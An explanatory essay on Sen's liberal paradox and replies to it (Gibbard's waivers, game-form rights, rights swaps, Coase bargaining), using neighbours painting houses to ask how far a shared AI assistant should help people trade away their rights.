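# Should an AI Mediator Help People Bargain Away Their Rights?

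## The liberal paradox and where a mediator comes in

The liberal paradox is a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970. It belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a collective decision. Roughly, the theorem says that a society cannot always both leave certain personal matters to the person concerned and follow its members' wishes wherever they all agree. For some combinations of preferences, if each person freely uses their own right, the result is one that everyone likes less than another they could have had. One well-known response is that people in this position should bargain, each agreeing not to use a right if the others do the same. An AI assistant that serves several people at once could help them find such bargains, and it is fair to ask whether it should.

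Alice and Bob are neighbours who share an AI assistant. Each may paint their own house as they like. Alice loves blue and hates red; Bob loves green and hates yellow. If each chooses independently, Alice will paint her house blue and Bob will paint his green. But Alice dislikes the idea of Bob's house being green so much that she would live in a red house if his were yellow. Bob dislikes the idea of Alice's house being blue just as much, and would live in a yellow house if hers were red. Because the assistant handles both neighbours' affairs and has a record of their complaints, it can work out that both would prefer red and yellow to blue and green, which neither of them knows.

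Alice and Bob are the assistant's principals, the people it serves and whose wishes it should act on. If it helps them come to terms, it acts as a mediator, which is a human or AI third party that helps people reach an agreement but cannot impose one. Whether it should help, and how far, depends on the kind of conflict the neighbours are in, which Sen's theorem describes exactly.

### Sen's three conditions

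A social choice rule takes everybody's preferences and returns a group ranking of the possible outcomes, or a choice among them. *Social Choice Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines such a rule broadly, as any function from combinations of individual inputs to collective results. Majority voting is a rule, and so is a dictatorship in which one fixed person's vote always wins. Even with only two voters and two options, there are 81 possible rules if ties are allowed, because the votes can fall in four ways and each can lead to any of three results. Social choice theorists therefore set conditions that any acceptable rule should meet and then find out which rules, if any, meet them.

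In the neighbours' case, an outcome is a colour for each house, such as "Alice blue, Bob green". There are four outcomes, and each neighbour ranks all four, including those that differ only in the colour of the other's house.

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, laid down three conditions:

1. Unrestricted preferences. The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings, however odd or ill-natured. The rankings themselves must be complete and consistent: someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.
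2. The weak Pareto principle. If everybody strictly prefers x to y, then x ranks above y for society.
3. Minimal liberalism. At least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of outcomes. A person is decisive over two outcomes if their preference between them settles which ranks higher for society, whatever anyone else thinks.

Minimal liberalism requires only that two people each get to decide one personal matter. Sen had in mind matters such as whether a person's walls are pink or white, or whether they sleep on their back or their belly, which a liberal would let that person decide even if a nosy majority objected. The condition requires two people because a dictatorship would satisfy it if it required only one.

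The Pareto principle in the list is also the less demanding of two versions, since it applies only when everybody strictly prefers one option to another. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) distinguishes it from the strong Pareto principle, which ranks x above y if at least one person prefers x and nobody prefers y. The usual definition of a Pareto improvement matches the strong version, because it requires only that at least one person is better off by their own judgment and nobody is worse off. Sen's theorem needs only the less demanding version, which makes the result harder to reject. Even someone who doubts that one person's preference should decide the matter when everyone else is indifferent will usually accept that a unanimous preference should carry some weight.

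Sen also asked little of the rule's output. The social ranking must not run in a circle, with x above y, y above z and z above x, because then every outcome has another ranked above it and none is best. The Marquis de Condorcet had shown in the eighteenth century that majority voting can produce such a circle even when every voter's preferences are consistent. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options satisfies five plausible conditions together. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), which applies Sen's theorem to the training of AI models, calls it stronger than Arrow's because it uses fewer conditions. Sen's theorem does drop two of Arrow's conditions, that the social ranking be fully transitive and that society's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. But it adds a condition about rights, so neither theorem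 is simply stronger than the other.

### The book case

Sen's own illustration involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads the book, or Lewd reads it, or no one does. Prude finds the book indecent and would like it to go unread. If somebody must read it, Prude would sooner do so in disgust than leave it to Lewd, who would enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, and would like even more to think of Prude having to. Their rankings are these:

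| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | No one reads | Prude reads |
| Middle | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Worst | Lewd reads | No one reads |

Whether a person reads a book is a strong candidate for a private matter. So let Lewd be decisive between "Lewd reads" and "no one reads", and Prude between "Prude reads" and "no one reads". The social ranking then follows in three steps.

1. Lewd prefers reading the book to leaving it unread. By Lewd's right, "Lewd reads" ranks above "no one reads".
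2. Prude prefers leaving it unread to reading it. By Prude's right, "no one reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
3. Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". By the Pareto principle, "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads".

These requirements form a circle, so no outcome satisfies them all. If Lewd gets the book, both of them would rather Prude had it. If Prude gets it, that violates Prude's right not to read it. If the book is thrown away, Lewd loses the right to read it.

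In the general proof, one person is decisive over outcomes x and y, another is decisive over z and w, and all four outcomes are different. Since preferences are unrestricted, the rule must handle the case where the first person ranks them w, x, y, z and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. The first person's right puts x above y, and the second person's right puts z above w. Both prefer w to x and y to z, so the Pareto principle puts w above x and y above z. The resulting ranking is circular, with x above y, y above z, z above w, and w above x. If the two pairs share an outcome, the circle has only three outcomes, as in the book example. If both people are decisive over the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it.

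*Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem* (Saari and Petron, 2006) attributes the failure of these mild conditions to lost information. When Lewd is decisive over "Lewd reads" and "no one reads", the rule ignores Prude's opinion about that pair. When Prude is decisive over "Prude reads" and "no one reads", it ignores Lewd's. The opinions that remain would be the same if Prude and Lewd both had circular preferences, preferring "Lewd reads" to "no one reads", "no one reads" to "Prude reads", and "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". The rule treats two people with consistent preferences the same way as two people with circular ones, so its ranking is circular too. Saari showed that every example of Sen's theorem that rests on decisive choices and unanimity has this form.

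The ignored opinions are also strong, in the sense that each person ranks another outcome between the two in question. Prude ranks "no one reads" above "Lewd reads" with such a gap, and Lewd ranks "Prude reads" above "no one reads" with one too. Saari and Petron call it a strong negative externality when a decisive choice goes against somebody who has such a gap in their ranking, and they prove that in every one of Sen's circles each person suffers at least one. Counting the outcomes in between is a crude measure of how much people mind, because adding an irrelevant outcome to the list may widen the gap even though nobody feels any differently. But the theorem shows that everybody in the circle has a complaint about what somebody else is free to do, which the usual talk of a clash between liberty and welfare leaves in the background. When each person controls something that the other badly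 wants changed, they may be able to make a deal.

### The painted houses

The example of Alice and Bob's houses is a version of a case from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, and it makes the possible deal easier to see. Each neighbour scores the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and each pair lists the colour of Alice's house first. Alice's scores are (blue, yellow) 4, (red, yellow) 3, (blue, green) 2 and (red, green) 1. Bob's are (red, green) 4, (red, yellow) 3, (blue, green) 2 and (blue, yellow) 1. Each cell in the table shows Alice's score first.

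| | Bob paints green | Bob paints yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Alice paints blue | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| Alice paints red | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The numbers show only the order of preference. A 4 is better than a 2 but not twice as good, and adding Alice's numbers to Bob's would make no sense.

If Bob paints green, Alice gets 2 from blue and 1 from red. If he paints yellow, she gets 4 from blue and 3 from red. Either way, she does better painting blue. Bob's position is the same, so he paints green whatever Alice does. When both choose freely, they therefore get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if Alice painted red and Bob painted yellow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player does better with one option whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither took it.

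The same table contains Sen's cycle. Alice's right to choose her own colour puts (blue, green) above (red, green), and Bob's right puts (red, green) above (red, yellow). But both prefer (red, yellow) to (blue, green), so each of these three outcomes ranks below another. A second cycle goes through (blue, yellow) instead of (red, green).

The numbers in the table don't show why Alice and Bob have their preferences. In Gibbard's version, they hate each other, and each would gladly live in an ugly house to make the other live in one. But the table would be the same if Alice merely found green hard to look at from her kitchen window and Bob felt that way about blue. Both are cases of nosy preferences, which are preferences about what other people do within their own private sphere. Some philosophers would give such preferences no weight.

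Saari and Petron credit Ben Fine with noticing in 1975 that the book case is also a prisoner's dilemma. The case has three outcomes and the table has four, but a second copy of the book makes a fourth possible, in which Prude and Lewd both read it. If Lewd likes that outcome best and Prude likes it least, their rankings fill the table just as Alice's and Bob's do, with "Lewd reads" in place of blue and green and "Prude reads" in place of red and yellow.

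Not every clash of rights allows such a bargain. Suppose Alice cares only that the two houses match, Bob cares only that they differ, and each house can be white or grey. If both houses start white, Bob repaints his grey, Alice repaints hers to match, Bob goes back to white, and Alice does the same. The rights alone produce this cycle, without the Pareto principle, and Saari and Petron construct a game with the same structure. Any change that pleases one neighbour annoys the other, so no Pareto improvement exists, and a mediator has nothing to suggest unless it brings in something else, such as money. The question of whether an assistant should help its principals bargain away their rights therefore arises only where their wishes overlap.

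The conflict also arises when rights are defined differently from the way Sen defined them. Sen makes Alice decisive over two complete descriptions of the street, which is a little strange. She really only chooses paint, and her choice rules out half of the table. Saari and Petron make the same point about the difference between games and social rankings. But the table already describes rights as choices of paint, and free choice still ends at 2 each. Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura, who had studied several ways of defining rights, concluded that the "problem persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights" they could think of. A more recent attempt to soften the conflict allows that people may describe the same events differently, so that a right might attach to an outcome as its holder understands it. According to Mapping Ignorance, a science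 blog, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle under those assumptions.

### What Sen concluded

Sen concluded in 1970 that even very mild liberal values can conflict with the Pareto principle, and that anyone who holds both has a problem of consistency. This was especially awkward for economists, who tended to treat the Pareto principle as the one value judgement nobody could object to and often saw it as an expression of individual liberty. Sen did not propose a better rule, but suggested that the guarantee of liberty may have to come from people "developing individual values that respect each other's personal choice". If Alice and Bob stopped minding about each other's houses, the table would change and free choice would serve them both well enough.

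In a 1976 paper that Chang quotes, Sen went further and wrote of "the unacceptability of the Pareto principle as a universal rule", though he granted that there is something very central in the idea that a community cannot reject what all its members prefer. The theorem rules out holding all three conditions together, but it doesn't settle which one to give up. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two scholars of law and economics whom Chang discusses at length, draw the opposite lesson from the same kind of conflict. They argue that anyone who gives weight to fairness for its own sake, which for them includes liberal rights, must sometimes favour legal rules that leave everyone worse off. They consider this a serious problem for fairness, not for the Pareto principle.

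Their challenge has some force against an assistant that keeps quiet. Blue and green would be the result of respecting two rights that, on this occasion, both right-holders would gladly give up. Judging by the table, the assistant's silence helps neither Alice nor Bob. Sen's side answers that a preference for red and yellow is mostly a preference about somebody else's house, and that people may have good reason not to act on everything they prefer. Alice might think that Bob's walls are none of her business and be a bit ashamed of minding them, but she would still rank the four outcomes as before.

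Both camps, though, picture someone who looks at the rankings and picks the outcome for the group. Gibbard and others pointed out that people can also waive or exchange their rights, so nobody has to pick for them. An AI assistant could either pick the outcome itself or help people waive or exchange their rights.

### Three things a mediator might do

Researchers already study AI systems as if they were social choice rules. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models an AI system as a function from the preferences of the people it affects to its behaviour. This makes it possible to measure how far the system meets the standard conditions of social choice theory, such as Pareto efficiency. Suppose the assistant decides the colours, with no further say from Alice and Bob. If it orders blue and green paint, it violates the Pareto principle, because both would have preferred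 something else. If it orders red and yellow, it overrides the choice that each of them had a right to make. Sen's theorem shows that no design can avoid every such case.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* finds the same paradox in training language models on human ratings. Two raters judge three possible answers about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that the matter is complicated. Deferring to one rater on one pair of answers and to the other on another pair ranks "complicated" above "fascist" and "not fascist" above "complicated". If both raters also prefer "fascist" to "not fascist", the ranking is circular. The logic is valid, but the example is less convincing as a case about rights than the book or the houses. Alice's walls are hers whether or not an assistant is involved, but a model gives its answer to everybody, so it is hard to see why the choice between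 any two answers should be one rater's private business.

Unlike a rule, a mediator cannot impose an outcome, so it does not have to choose between the Pareto principle and the neighbours' rights. Alice and Bob keep the right to choose and may decide for themselves not to use it. The mediator does have to decide how large a part to play, and there are at least three possibilities. All of them may end in the same cell of the table, with 3 each, so the numbers don't distinguish them.

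The assistant might carry out a trade that its principals already want. Alice and Bob have agreed over the fence on red and yellow. The assistant writes down the terms, orders the paint and books both painters for the same morning. This is useful because each neighbour would do even better by letting the other paint first and then not painting. Alice and Bob supplied both the idea and the information about who prefers what.

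The assistant might answer when a principal asks whether a trade exists. If Alice asks whether Bob would accept anything in return for not painting his house green, and the assistant knows he would, she would learn from an honest yes that Bob minds her blue house more than he loves his own green one. He may have mentioned this in confidence, and she can use it when they negotiate terms. Refusing to answer is not much safer if the assistant would have said no whenever the answer was no, because Alice can then infer that the answer is yes. She deserves some reply because her question concerns her own affairs, but it also concerns Bob's.

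The assistant might also propose a trade unasked. Suppose Alice has bought her blue paint and Bob his green, neither has thought of their colour as something to bargain with, and the assistant suggests red and yellow to them both. An assistant could do the most good here, since it may be the only party that knows both rankings, and without it the neighbours would stay at 2 each. But it also relies most here on its own reading of people. Alice might grumble about green and still be unwilling to live in a red house to avoid it, and her ranking in the table is only an assumption. The suggestion also changes Bob's situation even if he turns it down, because his green house was once just a matter of taste, and Alice now knows that he kept it by refusing a trade with her.

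## Rights that can be waived or exchanged

In Sen's theorem, nobody decides whether to use a right. The rule ranks "Lewd reads" above "no one reads" simply because Lewd prefers it, and it treats Prude's preference the same way. But people can choose not to use their rights, and they often promise not to. For example, a shopkeeper who is legally allowed to open on Sundays may agree with a neighbour to stay closed.

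In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Sen by arguing that people can waive or exchange their rights. He appealed to "a strong libertarian tradition of free contract", under which the holder of a right decides whether to use it or trade it for something else. If so, Prude and Lewd can each have their rights and still agree that Prude will read the book, which both prefer to Lewd reading it. Later writers have developed this reply in several ways, and they disagree about what a right is and what a person loses by giving one up.

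### Gibbard's waiver rule

Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007) sets out three versions of Gibbard's condition on rights. In the first, people are decisive over every pair of outcomes that differ only in their own private affairs. The neighbours who disagree about whether their houses should match show that this version is contradictory even without the Pareto principle. The second version protects a choice only if the person would make it whatever the others do. Each neighbour in the painted-houses example has the same favourite colour whatever the other does, so they keep their rights, which still conflict with the Pareto principle. In the third version, rights can lapse.

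Say that a person has the right to x over y and prefers x. Under Gibbard's third condition, the right lapses if a chain of available outcomes leads from x to some outcome z and meets three requirements:

1. Each outcome in the chain beats the one before it. Either everybody strictly prefers it, or somebody other than the right-holder prefers it and has a right to it over the one before.
2. The right-holder likes z no better than y.
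3. The outcome z is not y itself.

Under Gibbard's condition, a person gives up the right to have x chosen over y if using that right could lead others to respond in ways that leave the person no better off. Otherwise the right holds, and society may not choose y while x is available. Gibbard proved that a social choice rule can satisfy both this condition and the Pareto principle for all possible preferences.

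Prude has a right to choose "no one reads" over "Prude reads", and Lewd has a right to choose "Lewd reads" over "no one reads". If Prude used the first right, Lewd would use the second and read the book. Prude's right lapses because Prude likes that outcome even less than reading the book.

Lewd has a right to "Lewd reads" over "no one reads". The chain goes first to "Prude reads", because both people prefer it to "Lewd reads", but that is Lewd's favourite outcome, so it gives Lewd no reason to waive the right. Prude's right then leads from "Prude reads" to "no one reads", which the third requirement excludes because it is where Lewd started. Suzumura justifies this exclusion on the grounds that people who return to where they began have lost nothing and still have their right, whereas people who end up somewhere else may have no right that gets them out. The chain stops there, because only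 Lewd's own right leads any further. Lewd's right therefore holds and rules out "no one reads". The Pareto principle rules out "Lewd reads", so Prude reads the book.

In the book case only Prude gives anything up, whereas Alice and Bob share the burden more evenly. Suppose Bob paints yellow and Alice insists on blue instead of red. Bob's right then lets him switch to green, and Alice ends up with blue and green, which is worse for her (2) than red and yellow (3), so her right lapses. But if Bob paints green, a red house would give Alice her worst outcome, so she cannot lose by insisting on blue and her right holds. The same reasoning applies to Bob. The rights that hold rule out the two outcomes in which only one neighbour makes a sacrifice, and the Pareto principle rules out blue and green, leaving only red and yellow. In effect, each neighbour gives up a favourite colour on condition that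 the other does too.

This is an attractive result, but neither neighbour has done anything to bring it about. Gibbard speaks of people bargaining as they see fit, but under his condition their rankings determine when it would be prudent for them to yield. Prude might refuse to read an indecent book as part of any deal, even knowing that Lewd will read it instead. As the title of Kaushik Basu's 1984 paper *The Right to Give Up Rights* suggests, giving up a right is something for its holder to do. An assistant with both neighbours' rankings could run Gibbard's test and find that Alice's right had lapsed, even though she had not waived it in the ordinary sense.

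People may also misstate their rankings. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, shows this with another of Gibbard's examples. Edwin most wants to stay single, would next prefer to marry Angelina, and least wants her to marry the judge. Angelina most wants to marry Edwin, would next prefer that they both stay single, and least wants to marry the judge. Edwin has a right to stay single, and Angelina has a right to marry the judge. If they both tell the truth, Edwin can refuse Angelina knowing she won't marry the judge, so they both stay single.

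Suppose Angelina falsely declares that she would rather marry the judge than stay single. Edwin's refusal then appears to lead to the outcome he likes least, so his right to refuse lapses and he marries Angelina, as she wanted. Edwin can restore his right to refuse by lying too, declaring that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself. But unless Angelina then takes back her lie, she must marry the judge, which neither of them wants. Karni writes that whether such a result is just depends on what one thinks of choices based on threats, counter-threats and cheating.

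Alice could try the same trick. If she had wanted a red house all along, she would gain by telling the assistant she was set on blue, because Bob might then give up green to keep her from choosing blue, which she was never going to do.

Karni also objects that, under Gibbard's condition, people's rights depend on which other options are available. Suppose Lewd is abroad and cannot read the book. Prude can then refuse to read it without risking that Lewd will, so the right to refuse holds and no one reads. Once Lewd comes home, Prude has to read the book, even though the rule selects "Lewd reads" in neither case. Under this condition, a mediator that decides which options to consider could therefore take away someone's right merely by adding an option.

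### Kelly's amendments

Jerry Kelly, a social choice theorist, objected in 1976 that Gibbard's condition makes people give up their rights too easily. Under the condition, a right lapses even when the chain ends in something its holder likes exactly as much as y. Kelly thought that such a person is not harmed by using the right, and proposed that a right should lapse only if the chain ends in something worse than y. He also proposed that a right should hold if its holder could repair the damage through further moves that others could not undo.

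Suzumura proved in 1980 that no social choice rule can satisfy either amendment for all possible preferences, though both look sensible and Kelly believed that they left Gibbard's results more or less intact. His proof uses preferences much like those of the neighbours arguing about matching houses. Alice likes two white houses best and two grey ones next, and doesn't care which house is which colour if they differ. Bob most wants Alice's house to be grey and his to be white, likes the reverse next best, and doesn't care which colour the houses are if they match. Whenever one of them repaints, the other can respond by repainting too, leaving the first exactly as well off as before. All these rights lapse under Gibbard's condition, so society may choose any of the four outcomes, but under either amendment they all hold and together rule out every outcome.

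Suzumura later tried other repairs. One ignored the rights of anybody whose wishes about their own affairs depend on what others do, and even that failed once there were three people. Much of the difficulty comes from requiring the rule to work for all possible preferences, a requirement a mediator doesn't have to meet. The mediator has nothing to offer the neighbours who argue about matching. Kelly's stricter test for harm gives the same answer as Gibbard's condition for the painted houses.

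Kelly's further worry, which also applies to the painted houses, was that everyone in Gibbard's scheme looks ahead to what the others might do but assumes that the others don't look ahead themselves. Suzumura therefore considered what happens if each side can fully predict the other. Alice could then adopt a policy of painting red if Bob paints yellow and blue otherwise, and Bob, knowing this, would have a reason to paint yellow. For preferences exactly like those in the neighbours' table, Suzumura found that red and yellow becomes a stable outcome, but blue and green is stable too. Foresight makes the better outcome possible but doesn't ensure that the neighbours reach it, so a mediator still has a role.

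### Rights as permitted actions

In another reply, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that a right lets its holder fix some feature of the world, rather than ranking outcomes. On this view, if he has a right to live in New York or Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts, a social choice rule can rank only outcomes in which he lives there.

The economist Robert Sugden, and later Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, used game theory to make this idea precise. A game form lists the players, the strategies open to each of them, and the outcome of every combination of strategies. Adding the players' preferences makes it a game. On this account, people's rights consist of their freedom to choose any permitted strategy and other people's duty to keep to theirs. If Alice gives a party, she may invite Bob or not, and he may accept or decline an invitation, but he may not force his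 way in.

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura show that this can lead to a different conclusion from Sen's. A conformist and a non-conformist each own a white shirt and a blue one, and neither knows what the other will wear. The conformist most wants them both to wear white, and least wants to wear white while the other wears blue. He wears blue to avoid that risk. The non-conformist is just as cautious and wears white. The conformist now wishes he had worn white too. If he was decisive over that pair of outcomes, Sen's condition implies that society has violated his right, even though he chose his own shirt and nobody interfered.

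They also point out that some rights don't depend on their holder's wishes. A man who longs for martyrdom still has a right not to be persecuted by the state for his religion, and the government violates that right if it executes him because he wants it to. A game form can represent this by excluding the execution from the government's permitted strategies, whatever the man wants. Game forms can therefore represent inalienable rights, which the holder's consent alone can't remove.

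A game form can also include a power to waive a right. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, describe a smoker and a non-smoker who share a train compartment. If the railway company gives the non-smoker a right to clean air, the smoker may smoke only with the non-smoker's permission. If the company gives the smoker a right to smoke, the non-smoker can only put up with it or leave. The non-smoker would most like to stay in clean air and would rather leave than sit in smoke, while the smoker wants to smoke and would prefer to do it alone. The non-smoker therefore refuses permission in the first case and leaves in the second. The power to waive makes no difference here because the smoker offers nothing in return for permission, though an offer of money might change that.

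The constitutional economist James Buchanan also objected to Sen's picture of rights. He argued that choosing a complete social state settles everything in it and leaves nobody anything to decide. *Buchanan as Classical Liberal* argues similarly that only a dictator has full control over the outcome, so giving several people the right to rank outcomes would require several dictators. If rights are instead sets of permitted actions, everybody can exercise them at once, and "an outcome emerges without being chosen by any actor". People who dislike the outcome are then free to contract for a better one. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023), a history of the debate up to 1996, finds that critics writing decades apart reached the same conclusion, that Sen's liberalism is rather "illiberal".

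*Rights and Social Choice* (1987) goes further and contends that Sen's theorem shows no conflict between libertarian rights and the Pareto principle. It attributes the trouble to an unacceptable account of rights or to excessive demands on the social choice rule. The paper is right that there is no contradiction, since permitted actions cannot contradict each other as Sen's and Gibbard's rankings do. But people who use their rights may still dislike the result. When Prude and Lewd each own a copy of the book, they are still in a prisoner's dilemma, and Lewd reads although both would rather Prude did. For this reason, Suzumura holds that the conflict survives the new definition of rights, and the defence of Buchanan concedes that everyone may dislike the outcome of their separate choices.

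Suzumura argues that the conflict also returns when people choose which rights to have. In his example, two people must choose between two systems of rights, both of which leave each person free to read the book or not. One system also lets each person choose a religion, while the other has society choose one for both. Both people prefer the system with religious freedom, one for its consequences and the other on principle, so the Pareto principle selects it. Under that system, the wrong person again ends up reading the book. The example weakens the contract reply less than it seems to, because neither system allows the pair to make a binding agreement about reading.

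Sen doubted that game forms changed very much. Somebody has to decide which strategies to permit, and he thought the reasons for permitting them would again involve outcomes. "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'", he wrote in 1992, in a passage that Suzumura and Yoshihara quote. *Individual Rights and Legal Validity* (1996), which uses legal theory to examine how rights come into existence, also concludes that preferences belong in the formal study of rights.

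The permitted strategies determine whether Alice and Bob can trade. If they can only choose paint colours, they end up with 2 each. Suppose the law also lets them sign an agreement for red and yellow that takes effect only if both sign. If Bob signs, Alice gets 3 by signing and 2 by refusing. If he doesn't, she gets 2 either way. Signing can therefore help her but can't hurt her, and the same is true for Bob. The other payoffs don't change, and each neighbour can still refuse. This calculation assumes that a signed agreement holds.

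### Swapping the entitlements themselves

In 1987, Alon Harel and Shmuel Nitzan published a scheme that keeps Sen's decisive rights but lets people actually trade them, so that each person becomes decisive over a matter the other used to decide.

Suzumura applies their scheme to the book example. Prude starts out with the right to decide between "Prude reads" and "no one reads", and Lewd with the right to decide between "Lewd reads" and "no one reads". Prude ranks "no one reads" one place above "Prude reads" and two places above "Lewd reads", so Prude would rather control Lewd's reading. Lewd has a similar reason to want control of Prude's reading, since Lewd ranks "Prude reads" two places above "no one reads" and "Lewd reads" only one place above it. Saari and Petron use the same kind of gap to identify a strong externality.

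After the swap, Prude's new right ranks "no one reads" above "Lewd reads", and Lewd's ranks "Prude reads" above "no one reads". The Pareto principle still ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads". Putting "Prude reads" first, "no one reads" second and "Lewd reads" last satisfies all three requirements, so the paradox no longer arises.

Friedrich Breyer asked in 1990 whether reallocating rights could avoid the paradox. Suzumura, who cites Breyer's paper, thinks Harel and Nitzan's way of reallocating them fails on both logical and ethical grounds. The logical objection concerns a feature of their scheme that the book example doesn't show, which is that people can exchange single outcomes between their rights as well as whole rights. Suppose there are five outcomes, v, w, x, y and z. One person is decisive over x and y and over v and z, and another is decisive over v and x and over w and z. These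 rights can never contradict each other. If the first person gives up y for z, that person becomes decisive over x and z, and the second over w and y, while their other rights stay the same.

Suzumura finds it hard to see what such an exchange could mean, and the exchange can also create a contradiction. If the first person prefers x to z and z to v, while the second prefers v to x, their new rights put x above z, z above v, and v above x. In Harel and Nitzan's defence, the rankings that lead to the exchange in Suzumura's example don't produce this circle, which would appear only if the first person's preferences changed afterwards. But people do change their minds, and a system of rights should remain consistent when they do. The objection doesn't apply to an ordinary agreement in which Alice promises not to paint her house blue, because such a promise doesn't make anyone decisive over new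 pairs of outcomes.

The ethical objection is that Lewd now decides whether Prude reads a book, according to Lewd's own wishes. Suzumura calls this paternalism, which a liberal may well consider "the worst form of despotism imaginable". Paternalism seems the wrong word, since Lewd is hardly acting for Prude's good. Suzumura also gives little weight to Prude's agreement to the swap. But he is right that the scheme gives away more than it needs to.

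Suppose Alice and Bob swap control of their houses. Bob has Alice paint hers red, and she has him paint his yellow. Each gets a payoff of 3, the same as if each had promised to avoid a favourite colour. But under the swap, if Bob tires of red next spring, he can have Alice's house repainted orange. If she had only promised not to use blue, she could still choose any other colour. A waiver limited to one choice gives both neighbours the same benefit and lets each keep control of the other choices about their own house.

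### Would a constitution let people trade?

So far we have taken the neighbours' rights as given. In *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996), Dennis Mueller asks where such rights might come from. He supposes that all members of a community agree on a constitution and protect certain actions because doing so advances their own interests. Rights of this kind can produce a paradox much like Sen's. But Mueller argues that if the constitution's writers were correct about which actions to protect, such conflicts will be unlikely and will do little harm when they occur.

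It is less clear whether these people would also want to make the rights tradable. A power to waive them would help in the rare bad case, and anyone who didn't want to use it could ignore it. That is a good reason to include it, provided nobody can pressure a right-holder to give way. However, if the conflicts are rare and minor, bargaining over them would achieve little. People drafting a constitution might then decide that freedom of worship, say, is safer if nobody can ask anyone else to sell it. They would have less reason to worry about the colour of a house, and might not protect that choice at all in a street where everybody has to look at everybody else's walls.

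Mueller's argument also suggests that if an assistant kept finding neighbours who would gladly give up the same right, the right might be protecting the wrong thing. But the assistant might be exaggerating how much people mind what their neighbours do, and it would need to rule that out before offering anyone a trade.

The contract reply is right that if Alice's and Bob's rights include a power to waive them, they may agree on red and yellow without violating either person's rights, and a mediator may help them do it. But they might not make or keep such an agreement, because neither knows what the other would accept, and each would do better by breaking the agreement once it was made. Sen's answer to the contract solution is that enforcing it could mean watching people in the very private matters that the rights protect. The right to trade also doesn't imply that anyone should encourage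 them to do so. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, suggests that thinking about the paradox can change how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity". Alice and Bob both rank red and yellow above blue and green, but neither has yet said that they want to make a deal.

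## Coase's case for bargaining, and what cheap AI negotiation changes

Neighbours like Alice and Bob may never make a deal because deals take effort. Somebody has to find out what the other person wants, raise the subject, settle the terms and check that both sides keep to them. Economists call these burdens transaction costs. The British economist Ronald Coase gave the field's best-known account of what people would do without them. Some writers now expect AI agents to bring these costs close to zero.

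### Coase's argument

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase discussed a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. He argued that the harm runs both ways, because silencing the machinery to spare the doctor would harm the confectioner. He therefore thought the problem was "to avoid the more serious harm", not simply to restrain the confectioner, as most people would assume. A court ruled for the doctor in 1879, but Coase argued that if the two could have bargained easily, the ruling would have made no difference to whether the machinery ran. If the confectioner valued running it more than the doctor valued quiet, he would have bought the doctor's permission.

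Coase's example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. A third steer would destroy another $3 worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, keeping that steer costs him $3 in compensation. If it doesn't, the farmer will pay the rancher up to $3 not to keep it, so keeping it means turning down $3. Either way, the rancher keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3 on top of its other costs. The law has to settle who is liable, since otherwise there is nothing to trade, but the size of the herd doesn't depend on who is liable.

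The Chicago economist George Stigler named this result the Coase theorem in 1966. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) counts dozens of versions, many inconsistent with each other. In one that he considers valid, if people are rational and transactions cost nothing, bargaining leads to an efficient outcome whoever starts with the rights. An outcome is efficient if no Pareto improvement is possible. Under two further conditions, the outcome is also the same whoever starts with the rights. Roughly, moving money from one person to another must not change which outcome is efficient, and everyone must have enough money to bid what a thing is worth to them.

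Coase wrote that the costs of finding the other party, negotiating, drawing up a contract and inspecting the results prevent many deals. When they do, the law's initial allocation of rights may decide what happens. Coase analyzed bargaining without these costs to show that economists who assumed such a world had no need for the taxes they recommended in it. Medema points out that this analysis fills only 14 of the article's 44 pages.

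### Drums at night

Suppose Alice plays the drums. Playing at night is worth £30 a week to her, and quiet is worth £50 a week to Bob. These are sums of money, so it makes sense to add them up, unlike the scores for the painted houses.

If Alice has the right to play, Bob can pay her not to. Any price between £30 and £50 will suit them both, and they might settle on £40. If Bob has the right to quiet, Alice will offer at most £30 for permission to play and he will want at least £50, so they make no deal.

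| | Alice has the right to drum | Bob has the right to quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Quiet | Quiet |
| Payment | Bob pays Alice £40 | None |
| Alice's position | £40 | £0 |
| Bob's position | £10 | £50 |

The night is quiet in both cases, which gives Alice and Bob a combined benefit of £50, compared with £30 if she played. The law affects only who pays, but that makes a difference of £40 a week to each of them.

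Sen gave rights their own weight when ranking outcomes. In Coase's argument, a right is a starting position in a negotiation, and its holder loses nothing by selling it at a price they accept.

### Changing the numbers

Suppose Bob can afford only £20. If he has the right to quiet, nothing changes. If Alice has the right to drum, he can't offer the £30 she wants, so she keeps drumming. Yet Bob minds the noise as much as before, and would still refuse to sell a right to quiet for less than £50. He could borrow the money if quiet earned him an income, for example by letting him teach piano at home, but better sleep wouldn't give him the money to repay a loan. A mediator looking for a cash deal would find none and might conclude that there was no problem to solve. It would do better to look for something else Bob could offer, such as walking Alice's dog.

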